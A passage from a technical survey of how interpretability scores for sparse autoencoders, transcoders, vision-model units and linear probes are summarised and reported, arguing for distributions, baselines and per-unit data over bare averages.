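| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.63 |

P's explanation is somewhat too broad, while Q's misses most of what activates the latent. Only four possible scores are higher than 0.71, the score for always predicting "inactive".

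With 14 answers, a latent with a true accuracy of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.11, so sampling noise would badly blur a histogram of these scores. The mean is far more precise. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.13, the mean of 1,000 latents has a standard error of 0.004. The third decimal of the mean is still mostly noise, but papers that use the metric sometimes print it, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does for each of its SAEs.

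Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier researchers struggled to find statistically significant differences in automatic interpretability between types of SAE. Similar means don't establish that the distributions are alike, though there may have been no difference to find.

### Transcoders and a wider distribution for SAEs

A *transcoder* resembles an SAE but has a different task. An SAE reconstructs a layer's output from that same output, while a transcoder predicts the output from the layer's input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the two on the MLP layers of language models. They also introduced the *skip transcoder*, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

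$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x+b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, the $W$s are learned weights, the $b$s are learned constants, and TopK works as it does in a TopK SAE. The direct path handles the linear part of the layer's computation, so the latents can represent the rest.

The team scored about 500 latents per dictionary by detection and fuzzing, using 50 active and 50 inactive texts for each latent. The skip transcoders had higher mean scores on every model.

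| Model | Detection: SAE | Detection: skip transcoder | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Unusually, the paper also plots the score distributions, which are wider for SAEs than for transcoders. It presents the narrower distribution as a further advantage of transcoders, but a user who needs only a few excellent latents might still prefer the wider one.

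Suppose the detection scores are bell-shaped, with the real means but invented standard deviations of 0.15 for SAEs and 0.10 for skip transcoders. On Pythia 160M, about 5% of SAE latents and 8% of transcoder latents would score at least 0.95, so transcoders would have the larger share of high scores as well as the higher mean. On Gemma, where the means are closer, the figures would be 10% for SAEs and 6% for transcoders, and the cumulative curves would cross at about 0.87. Readers would need the unit scores to check this directly.

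The active texts covered ten bands of activation strength. As activation weakened, explanations lost accuracy more slowly for transcoders than for SAEs, which suggests that transcoders' higher means don't come only from the texts with the strongest activation.

The main text also doesn't report the number of dead latents, which would be useful to know because the team trained without the auxiliary loss term that many TopK recipes use to revive them. Plots of firing frequency looked similar for SAEs and skip transcoders, which makes it less likely that dead latents explain the gap.

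*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence for the transcoders' advantage. Its test model has an MLP layer designed to output sums of a few entries from a known dictionary of 8,192 directions. Transcoders did better than SAEs on every metric, across several types of sparsity with three seeds for each. But this comparison also relies on averages, such as the mean similarity between learned and true directions.

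### Averages over known features

In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score all 4,096 latents of a standard SAE against the known features, which avoids the problem of sampling. They report mean precision and mean recall alongside mean F1.

Even reporting mean precision, recall and F1 together leaves out a lot. If every latent has a precision and a recall of 0.75, the mean F1 is 0.75. If half the latents have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and the other half have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, mean precision and mean recall are still 0.75, but mean F1 is 0.67. In the second case, half the latents miss many occurrences of their feature and the others have many false positives. This matters here because recall rises and precision falls as the number of active latents per input increases.

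Several latents may also resemble the same feature. A dictionary full of accurate copies of the same few features would have a high mean F1, so the benchmark separately reports the number of distinct features matched divided by the number of latents.

For comparison, the team trained a supervised probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features and reported a mean F1 of 0.974 and a median of 0.978. The small gap suggests a short tail of harder features. The best SAEs had a mean of about 0.88, and a median would have helped to show whether most latents fell slightly short or a minority failed badly.

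The benchmark counts dead latents over a million samples. That is plenty, because its rarest features appear in about one sample in 2,000, so a latent that tracked one properly should fire around 500 times. The count is useful alongside F1 but can't replace it. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, never had dead latents but had poor F1.

The shaded bands in the benchmark's plots show the standard deviation across five training seeds. For most SAEs they are too narrow to see. They don't show how much the latents within one dictionary differ.

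### Choices in recent papers

Papers from the second half of 2026 still mostly print averages, and small choices in how they calculate them can make a large difference.

One such choice is how to combine the results on active and inactive texts. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a judge sees four active and four inactive texts for each of 1,000 latents. If $r^+$ is the share of active texts that the explanation matches and $r^-$ the share of inactive texts that it correctly rejects, the latent's score is

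$$\frac{2r^+r^-}{r^++r^-}$$

or 0 if both shares are 0. A constant answer makes one share zero and so scores 0, which corrects the weakness of plain accuracy on an uneven test. But the chance level is now harder to state. A judge who guesses each text at random averages about 0.43, and about 12% of latents scored by guessing would get exactly 0. A pile at zero could therefore come from vague explanations, very narrow ones or bad luck.

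Scores also depend on the choice of models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a bypass for massive activations, which are a few extremely large values inside a network. For each condition, it scores the 100 most important latents and 100 random live ones. The score is the probability that the judge ranks an active text above an inactive one, so 0.5 is chance. Two language models took turns as explainer and judge. For the important latents on Pythia 1.4B, the bypass raised the mean from 0.55 to 0.73 with one assignment of roles and from 0.67 to 0.74 with the other, so one gain was more than twice the other. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the scores fell.

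*ScopeSAE* uses a single prompt to have GPT-4o read the texts that activate a latent most strongly, describe the latent and score it against a rubric. It has no separate prediction test. The team checked these scores against human annotators, but looking only at the strongest examples can hide polysemanticity.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests whether latents that switch off when a phrase gains a word are harder to interpret than latents that stay on. The team gathered more than 100 candidates per group so that 100 would remain after filtering. This keeps the sample sizes equal, but the mean covers only latents that can be scored. If one group lost more candidates than the other, that would itself be a finding, so the number of replacements in each group should be reported alongside the mean. The paper found a slight tendency towards lower scores in the group that switched off, but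 the error bars often overlap, and it is appropriately cautious about the result.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) plots the full distributions of SAEBench detection scores for latents that reappear when training is repeated and for latents that don't. The latents that reappear score higher, and many more of them score exactly 1. The plot shows that much of the difference is at the top of the scale, which two means could not show. But each score is based on 14 answers, so a latent with a true accuracy of 0.95 has a 49% chance of a perfect score, and the bar at 1 contains many latents that are good but imperfect.

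*Shaped SAEs* (2026) publishes dashboards, pages that show when a latent fires, only for latents with a detection score above 0.7. These are convenient for browsing, but readers can't recover the average or the lower part of the score distribution from them. The detection test uses 16 texts per latent, so about 4% of latents with worthless explanations would pass the threshold by guessing.

### Scores for 70 million units in vision models

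In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 image models and examined more than the average scores. Most of the units are neurons or channels. A channel applies the same detector at every position in an image, and the researchers average its activation over those positions.

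Their score automates an existing test taken by human participants. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. The participant then chooses which of two new images activates the unit more, so chance accuracy is 0.5.

The automatic version replaces the participant with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. Call the strongly activating examples $E^+$ and the weakly activating ones $E^-$. The calculation has four steps:

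1. For each new image $q$, compute its average similarity to $E^+$ and to $E^-$.
2. Subtract the second average from the first to get $\Delta(q)$, which is high if $q$ looks like the strongly activating examples.
3. Compare the new image that really does activate the unit, $q^+$, with the one that doesn't, $q^-$, and convert the result into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \sigma\bigl(c\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\bigr)$$

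4. Average $p$ over 20 such tasks.

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. The constant $c$ controls how quickly the probability approaches 0 or 1. It is the only value the team fitted, using 5% of the units with human scores.

In a validation on 767 units that people had already rated, drawn from nine models, the correlation between automatic and human scores was 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for individual units.

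The lower figure mostly reflects noise in the human scores, because each rests on only about 30 answers. To estimate the *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation that such noisy data allow, the team simulated 30 new answers per unit, using the unit's observed score as the probability of a correct answer. The ceiling was 0.82. This is approximate because the observed scores already contain noise, but 0.80 is clearly close to the limit. Without more human data, a better automatic score might not show a higher correlation.

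The team also tested whether the automatic scores predict how well people understand units that nobody had rated. In each of two models, they picked the 42 such units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 people for the test. As predicted, participants did best on the high-scoring units, worse on random ones and worst on the low-scoring ones. The low end of the distribution therefore contains units that people find hard to understand.

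Across the 835 models, the averages ran only from 0.80 to 0.91. The main plot sorts the models by average and shows a band from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each model's unit scores. The top of the band is at about 0.95 for nearly all models. The bottom varies much more, and most of the difference between averages comes from these low-scoring units.

Models with similar averages can also have bands of very different widths. The team drew histograms for 15 models, five with the narrowest bands, five with medium bands and five with the widest. The histograms for models with narrow and medium bands had one peak and a tail towards low scores. Those for models with wide bands tended to have two peaks, a large one at about the same score as the other models' peak and a small one just above 0.5, where units are mostly uninterpretable.

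A hypothetical calculation shows how much a group of bad units can explain differences between averages. If the good units average 0.91 and the bad ones 0.52, a model needs 28% bad units for its average to fall to 0.80, the bottom of the observed range. With 15% bad units, the average is 0.85, the same as in a model where every unit scores 0.85. The 5th percentile distinguishes these two models, since it is about 0.52 in the first and 0.85 in the second. A percentile band can't replace the histogram, though, because it doesn't distinguish two peaks from one long tail and it misses a bad group with fewer than 5% of the units.

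The study excludes *constant* units, those whose activation varies by less than $10^{-8}$ over the whole ImageNet training set of 1.3 million images. These include units stuck at a value above zero as well as dead units. According to the published shares, 256 of the 835 models had no constant units, 89 had more than 1% and 22 had more than 5%. If constant units counted as 0.5, a model's average of 0.85 would fall by 0.0035 with 1% of them and by 0.0175 with 5%. The exclusion is therefore harmless for most models, but it could change the rank of a few because the averages span only 0.11.

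### A human study with a different baseline

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that participants in the test that Zimmermann and colleagues automated can sometimes choose the correct image by elimination. If one new image shows corn and so do the weakly activating examples, a participant can correctly choose the other image without knowing what the unit detects.

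To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal little about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above this baseline | 23 | 26 |
| Share of the possible gain above the baseline | 57% | 57% |

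The authors conclude that the ranking of the two models reverses, which is true if one subtracts the baseline. But a model with a higher baseline has less room to improve, and dividing by the available room, as in the last row, produces a tie. It is safer to conclude that the original three-point lead isn't evidence that ResNet-50 is more interpretable. The automatic score also uses the weakly activating images, so the ranking of 835 models may have the same flaw.

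Colin and colleagues replaced this test with a clicking task, in which participants have no wrong answer to eliminate. Participants study the images that most strongly activate a latent, with the active regions highlighted, then click where they expect it to activate in a new image. The score depends on how active the latent is at that point compared with the rest of the image, and clicking a point of average activation scores 0.5. A separate group of participants described latents in their own words.

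The team tested SAE latents from six image models and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. The scores weren't normally distributed for any model, so the team reported medians and a histogram for each. The median click score was 0.86 for a model trained on labelled images and between 0.71 and 0.80 for four general-purpose models of about the same size. They also reported the share of dead latents, which was at most 2.5%, and the number of latents tested, which ranged from 545 to 1,305 per model.

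After a pilot with 80 neurons, the team chose to test many latents a few times each. They repeatedly drew smaller sets from the pilot data and found that the average varied less with 30 neurons (a standard deviation of 0.014) than with all 80 neurons and three trials on a single image (0.028). With 60 neurons, the standard deviation was 0.006, but that figure is too low because each draw included three-quarters of the pilot neurons. The results match sampling without replacement, and the same calculation gives about 0.013 for 60 neurons drawn from a model with thousands.

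Testing many latents is still the right way to estimate a model's average, but it is a poor way to show a distribution. The main click experiment had 1,677 trials per model, or about 1.3 to 3.1 per latent, so much of the spread in the histograms must come from individual clicks rather than from differences between latents.

The two studies have compatible results on whether more capable models are harder to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of −0.5 to −0.6 between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy. Colin and colleagues' estimates for the same benchmark are almost the same, at −0.48 for clicks and −0.48 and −0.60 for two measures based on descriptions. Correlations of this size are not significant with only six models, but the lack of significance doesn't support Colin and colleagues' claim that interpretability is independent of capability.

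### What the studies publish

The table compares the studies for which the treatment of spread is clear.

| Study | Units scored | Dead or unscored units | Main summary | Spread across units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | 1,000 latents per SAE | Dead latents excluded | Mean accuracy | Not in the main results |
| Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose | About 500 latents, or 50 for simulation | Not stated in the main text | Mean | Distributions plotted |
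| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | All 4,096 latents | Included, with a separate count of dead latents | Mean precision, recall and F1 | No, the bands cover seeds |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Over 70 million units, without first and last layers | Constant units excluded, shares published | Mean | Percentile band, and histograms for 15 models |
| Colin and colleagues | 545 to 1,305 latents per model | Share of dead latents given, very frequent latents excluded | Median | Histogram for each model |
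| *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | 141 of 150 sampled latents | Nine failed a density screen | Share at 0.5 or above | Counts at two thresholds |
| *Beyond a Bag of Features* | Up to 100 latents per group and layer | Unscored latents replaced | Mean | Error bars on means |

Karvonen and colleagues offer code, trained SAEs and an interactive results browser. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose offer code and some trained transcoders, and Zimmermann and colleagues offer code and interactive visualisations. The code from the Boltz-1 study also stores whether each latent beat chance in a significance test. None of these releases is described as including a complete table of unit scores, although a repository may contain one. Anyone with the code and models can recompute the scores, but they would have to rerun the full evaluation, and the judge model may have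 changed since.

### Reasons to print one number

A leaderboard can sort SAEs by their mean score and still have columns for the share of live latents and the 10% and 90% quantiles. This would be easier to read than a full distribution for every SAE in SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues refuse to combine their eight metrics into a single score because users have different priorities and any weighting would be arbitrary, and the same objection applies to reducing the scores within one metric to a mean.

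Expense is a better argument against reporting distributions, but it applies only to collecting the scores. The interpretability test in SAEBench takes about nine minutes per SAE and produces 1,000 unit scores, and computing quantiles from them takes almost no extra time. Measuring the distribution's shape accurately is more expensive, because raising the number of answers per latent from 14 to 200 requires 14 times as much judging. At the earlier estimate of about $12 per 1,000 latents, 200 SAEs would cost roughly $2,400. A benchmark could reasonably run the short test on every SAE and the long one only on the few with the highest scores.

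Averages are also more reliable than individual scores. In the vision study, the automatic score matched human judgments far better for models than for units, and the gap widened with similarity measures that need less compute. When LPIPS, an older measure, replaced DreamSim, agreement on models stayed strong, but the correlation for units fell from 0.80 to 0.50. An average can therefore rank models well even when individual scores are poor, which is a good reason to trust the ranking. However, a high correlation between model averages doesn't validate claims about particular units, such as a list of the best ones.

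NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to fill in a checklist. Under its guidelines, authors should state what source of variation an error bar captures and whether the bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. For asymmetric distributions, they should avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. Interpretability scores can easily have this problem. If the maximum score is 1, and 80% of units score 1 while the rest score 0.5, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.2. A symmetric bar of one standard deviation would then reach 1.1, while quantiles would stay within the scale.

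### What a reader needs to recompute a summary

No author can anticipate every summary that readers will want. A paper can let them compute their own by publishing five things:

- *Unit counts.* The size of the dictionary or layer, and the number of units sampled from it.
- *Dead and unscored counts.* The number of dead units, with the number of tokens tested, and the number of other units without a score, with the reason for each.
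- *The sampling rule.* Whether units came from the whole dictionary, from live units or from a filtered pool. If the sample used frequency bands, readers also need the size of each band.
- *Trials per unit.* The number of active and inactive texts, and the score of an uninformative baseline.
- *A file of unit scores with firing frequencies.* One row for every sampled unit, including those without a score.

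The file should store counts of correct answers instead of a finished score. Its rows might look like this:

| Unit | Firing frequency | Active texts correct | Inactive texts correct | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.02% | 46 of 50 | 49 of 50 | Scored |
| 18 | 0 | – | – | Dead |
| 19 | 0.00001% | – | – | Too few active texts |
| 20 | 12% | 31 of 50 | 28 of 50 | Scored |

A reader can use the counts to compute accuracy, balanced accuracy or the score used in *Beyond Token Scale*, and to estimate how much of the spread is trial noise. The reader can use the frequencies to compute a frequency-weighted mean. If units were sampled by frequency band, a uniform mean should weight each sampled unit by the number of units in its band divided by the number sampled from that band.

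The status column lets readers calculate how much the missing scores could change the mean. If scores run from 0 to 1, assigning 0 to every unscored unit gives the lowest possible sample mean, and assigning 1 gives the highest. The difference between these means equals the share of units without a score. In the Boltz-1 study, nine of 150 latents were unscored, so the difference is 0.06.

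## What probing papers report

In *probing*, researchers start with a concept, such as "this text is in French", and look for it in the model's activations, whereas in explanation scoring they start with a unit and try to describe it. To probe for a concept, researchers collect texts with and without it, run them through the model, and train a simple classifier, the *probe*, to distinguish the two groups using only the activations. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain information about the concept, although the model may not use it.

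An ordinary linear probe computes a weighted sum over every unit in a layer. A *k-sparse probe* can use at most $k$ units, so with $k = 1$ it tests a single neuron or latent. Trying every set of $k$ units is usually too slow, so a common shortcut is to rank units by how much their average activation differs between the two groups of texts being classified, then train the probe on the top $k$.

Probing scores vary across concepts as well as units. Probing 10,000 neurons individually for 100 concepts gives a million scores, one for each pair of neuron and concept. A paper might find the highest score for each concept and report only the average of those 100 scores. Readers then can't see how many neurons came close to the best one for a concept, or how much scores differ between concepts.

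### The best of many units

Taking the highest score is reasonable if a concept has one dedicated neuron, because an average over thousands of irrelevant neurons would hide it. But the highest score rises with the number of neurons searched even if none of them is informative. This would happen, for example, if every neuron in a layer had a true accuracy of 0.5 and researchers tested each one on 100 texts, with independent errors.

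| Neurons searched | Expected highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 |

Comparing models by their best neuron's score can be misleading when the models differ in size. The smallest Pythia model has 12,288 neurons, and the 6.9-billion-parameter one has 524,288. Under the same assumptions, the best neuron would score about 0.69 in the small model and 0.73 in the large one, even if neither contained any information about the concept. Comparisons between small and large SAEs have the same problem.

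Researchers can correct this by choosing the neuron on one set of texts and reporting its score on another. A high score due to chance on the first set doesn't carry over, so the expected score of an uninformative neuron returns to 0.50.

Held-out selection removes the bias, but it can still pick the wrong neuron. If one neuron has a true accuracy of 0.65 and 10,000 others are at chance, a selection set of 100 texts will rank the good neuron first only about one time in five, and the reported score will average about 0.53. With 1,000 texts, the best of the other neurons would score only about 0.56, so the good one would almost always rank first.

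### Neurons in models of different sizes

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applies sparse probing to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It covers over 100 features in ten categories, including programming languages, parts of speech, facts about people, and compound words such as "social security". The main score is F1 on held-out data.

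For the compound words, they took the 100 neurons with the largest difference in average activation, trained a probe on each, and plotted the 50 highest scores. Usually one to five neurons stood out, but the rest of the top 50 also scored well. Someone who saw only the best score couldn't tell this pattern from a single good neuron among useless ones. Most of the thousands of neurons in a layer may well be near chance for a given concept, but this plot can't show that because it covers only neurons chosen for their large differences.

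F1 also has no fixed chance level. If a share $\pi$ of the examples contain the feature, a probe that always answers "yes" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

The baseline score is 0.20 for the programming-language tasks, where about 11% of examples are positive, and 0.67 for the task on people's gender, where half are. A score of 0.67 is therefore far above the baseline on the programming-language tasks but no better than the baseline on the gender task. The team also used a measure that accounts for class imbalance and got largely the same results.

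A neuron with a high F1 can still have more than one meaning. One neuron scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but paper titles made up less than half of its activations on the full text. The rest were section titles. The test's negative examples were a random sample of all other tokens, so few were section titles.

To study model size, the team varied $k$ from 256 down to 1, took the highest held-out F1 over a model's layers, and averaged over the features in each category. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the features behaved differently:

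- Programming languages and facts about people tended to become concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew.
- Parts of speech and compound words changed surprisingly little.
- For some of the simplest text features, the smallest models used the fewest neurons.

The paper suggests two processes that push scores in opposite directions as models grow. Large models can dedicate neurons to features that small models don't represent separately. They can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. The best single neuron for "all capitals" would then score lower in the large model, even though that model represents more detail. An average over both kinds of feature could show no change with size even if nearly every feature had changed.

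Choosing the best layer by its held-out score also favours deeper models slightly. The smallest model has six layers and the largest has 32. If all layers were equally good and each F1 had an independent error of 0.01, the maximum would be too high by about 0.013 in the small model and 0.021 in the large one. This bias could matter only for small differences between models.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

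If SAE latents correspond to real concepts, a probe built from a few of them should do well, especially with little training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 binary classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, spam and basketball players.

The probes were scored by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC. It is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

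The comparison simulated someone choosing among several methods. For each dataset, the team trained five kinds of ordinary probe, picked the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then added SAE probes with 16 or 128 latents and repeated the procedure. The difference between the two test scores is the benefit of having SAEs available.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding methods can lower the score because each one is another chance to pick a probe that did well on the validation data by luck. SAE probes also brought no meaningful average gain when training data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, they often did worse than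 logistic regression.

How often SAE probes outperformed the baselines depended on how strong the baselines were. In the main experiments, ordinary probes read only the last token of a text. In a further comparison, the researchers also let SAE probes use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, then gave the baselines a similar advantage by letting them learn which tokens to attend to.

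| SAE probes may use | Baselines may use | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either | Either | 8.7% |

The paper describes this as a test on 60 random datasets, but its results table has 46 rows, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. With so few wins, each percentage is a rough estimate.

The 113 datasets aren't independent pieces of evidence. Twenty-one of them are the compound-word tasks from Gurnee and colleagues, so one family of similar tasks supplies 19% of the average. Researchers who use the datasets to estimate uncertainty should resample families first and then tasks within each family, as a nested bootstrap does with training runs.

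In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use a smaller set of 35 yes-or-no tasks from five sources, which cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. They select the top $k$ latents by difference in average activation, where $k$ is one, two or five, and their plots condense the tasks into one score per SAE for each $k$. If all 35 tasks count equally, a source that supplies more tasks has more influence. Averaging within each source first would give the five sources equal weight.

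These probing scores differed little between types of SAE, although every SAE clearly beat the baseline of 0.65 from individual dimensions of the model's activations. Two SAEs with the same average could still differ on every task, if one scored 0.10 higher on half the tasks and 0.10 lower on the rest. Because every SAE is tested on the same tasks, researchers could plot the difference in scores for each task.

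### Ties at the top

Many probing tasks are so easy that several methods get nearly perfect scores. These ties pull the average difference between methods towards zero, just as dead units scored as zero pull down an all-unit mean. If half the datasets are tied, the average difference across all datasets is half the average across the untied ones.

In the 46-row table from Kantamneni and colleagues, the ordinary last-token probe's scores range from 0.618, for identifying texts on digestive diseases, to 1.000. The mean is 0.93 and the median is 0.98. Its scores on eleven datasets round to 1.000. The next table, calculated from those rows, compares this probe with the one that learns which tokens to attend to.

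| AUROC of the last-token probe | Datasets | Average change with the attention probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or higher | 21 | −0.003 |
| 0.80 to 0.99 | 18 | −0.003 |
| Below 0.80 | 7 | +0.052 |
| All | 46 | +0.006 |

The new probe improved all seven of the hardest tasks, two of them by about 0.09, although the overall gain was only 0.006. Grouping by the old probe's score exaggerates the improvement on the hardest tasks, because some datasets are in the bottom group by chance. The exaggeration is probably small, since the test sets average nearly 2,000 examples.

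Ties can also affect how often a method is picked. With very little training data, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the team broke these ties in favour of SAEs. The number of times their procedure picked an SAE probe is therefore a poor measure of how often SAEs were better.

Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chat model. Their ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on 4,046 training examples, 1.0 on 1,014 validation examples and 0.999 on 3,850 examples from other sources, which included new *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). No other method could do visibly better. Single SAE latents did worse even on the training data. Probes that used several latents nearly matched the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt but fell further behind on new ones.

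The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations to see how much relevant information the SAEs lose. The table shows how much worse these probes perform than a probe on the original activations.

| SAE | Training data | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

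On familiar prompts, both SAEs lose very little information, and the original loses slightly less than the fine-tuned one. On new prompts, the losses are more than 15 times as large, and the fine-tuned SAE loses less. The reversal may be noise, but a benchmark with only familiar prompts would have missed most of the information loss.

Small differences in AUROC can matter even near 1. Suppose a probe's scores for harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves of equal width, and the operator allows one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts. A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 would miss about 10% of harmful prompts, and one with 0.9999 would miss about 1.5%. For a monitoring system, the share of harmful prompts missed at a fixed false-alarm rate is more informative than another digit of AUROC.

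A perfect score can also come from a flaw in the data. In an early version of the harmful-request dataset, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could do well by detecting question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent that separated three news-topic datasets with an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently by responding to text length. Another latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but scored only 0.64 after the team translated the test prompts into French.

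### A separate baseline for each task

A probe may also succeed by memorising its training examples. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb without using information about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to measure this ability. For part-of-speech tagging, the researcher gives each distinct word a random tag and applies it to every occurrence of that word. Every "walk" might become an adjective. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on the random tags and computes

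$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If two probes both get 97% on the real task but get 70% and 92% on the control task, their selectivities are 27 and 5 points. The second probe's success is weaker evidence about the model because the probe can learn almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. They also found that two layers of ELMo, an early language model, had nearly the same tagging accuracy but very different selectivity.

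*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but critics have questioned what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve the control task without learning any weights, by returning the tag a word had in training and guessing the most common tag for new words. If 5% of test tokens are new words and the most common tag covers 20% of them, the table's accuracy is 1 − 0.05 × 0.80, or 96%.

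*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on how clearly the activations identify each word, as well as on the probe. A probe could have lower selectivity on one model than on another just because the first model represents words more distinctly. This makes selectivity more useful for comparing probes on one model than for comparing models.

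Control tasks of this kind also need inputs that recur. A headline usually appears only once, so random labels assigned to training headlines can't help a probe predict those assigned to test headlines. Control accuracy would be near chance, and selectivity would reduce to accuracy above chance. For such datasets, a probe trained only on text length or punctuation is a more informative baseline. Whichever baseline they use, researchers should subtract it task by task before looking at the distribution, because an average baseline could be far too low for some tasks and too high for others.

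### Distributions of activations

A distribution of activations shows how strongly one unit fires across many texts, unlike a distribution of scores. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) use these activation distributions to compare SAEs with the models they were trained on. For news articles, they plot a unit's activations separately for world news, sports, business and science. If the four curves overlap completely, the unit can't distinguish the topics.

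They turn this into a score with the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. If $f_i$ is the distribution of a unit's activations for concept $i$, and $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions, the unit's score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Identical distributions give 0, and distributions with no overlap give 1. The paper then averages $D$ over all units. The table shows its results for Gemma 2 2B.

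| Dataset | Model's own neurons | SAE with 16,000 latents | SAE with 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAEs score higher on average on every dataset, but averages over units don't show how the scores are distributed, even though the scoring uses whole activation distributions. This matters because a unit whose activations all belong to one concept automatically scores 1. On news topics, the smaller SAE's average of 0.650 could come from 45% of its latents getting this automatic score and the rest averaging 0.366, the same as the model's neurons, or from every latent scoring 0.650.

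Some automatic scores may reflect rarity rather than clear meaning. A latent that fires on only one article in the dataset fires on only one topic. If it fires on two random articles, they share a topic about a quarter of the time. Plotting $D$ against the number of activations would show how much of the SAEs' advantage comes from latents with too little data.

A neuron can also have a high $D$ without being monosemantic in the usual sense. A neuron whose activation was always 10 for world news, 20 for sports, 30 for business and 40 for science would get a perfect score while responding to all four. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a neuron may still count as monosemantic because its activation identifies the topic. Their criterion is a reasonable measure of how much information the neuron carries, but a person would still need four descriptions to explain the neuron.

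The measure has some practical value. The team tried to remove one concept from a model while leaving the others intact. Across models and datasets, the average $D$ had a correlation of 0.77 with how selectively this worked for methods that suppress only some of a unit's activations, and 0.66 for a method that switches units off completely. Each data point is an average for a whole model or SAE on one dataset, so these correlations don't show that $D$ identifies which individual units are best to suppress.
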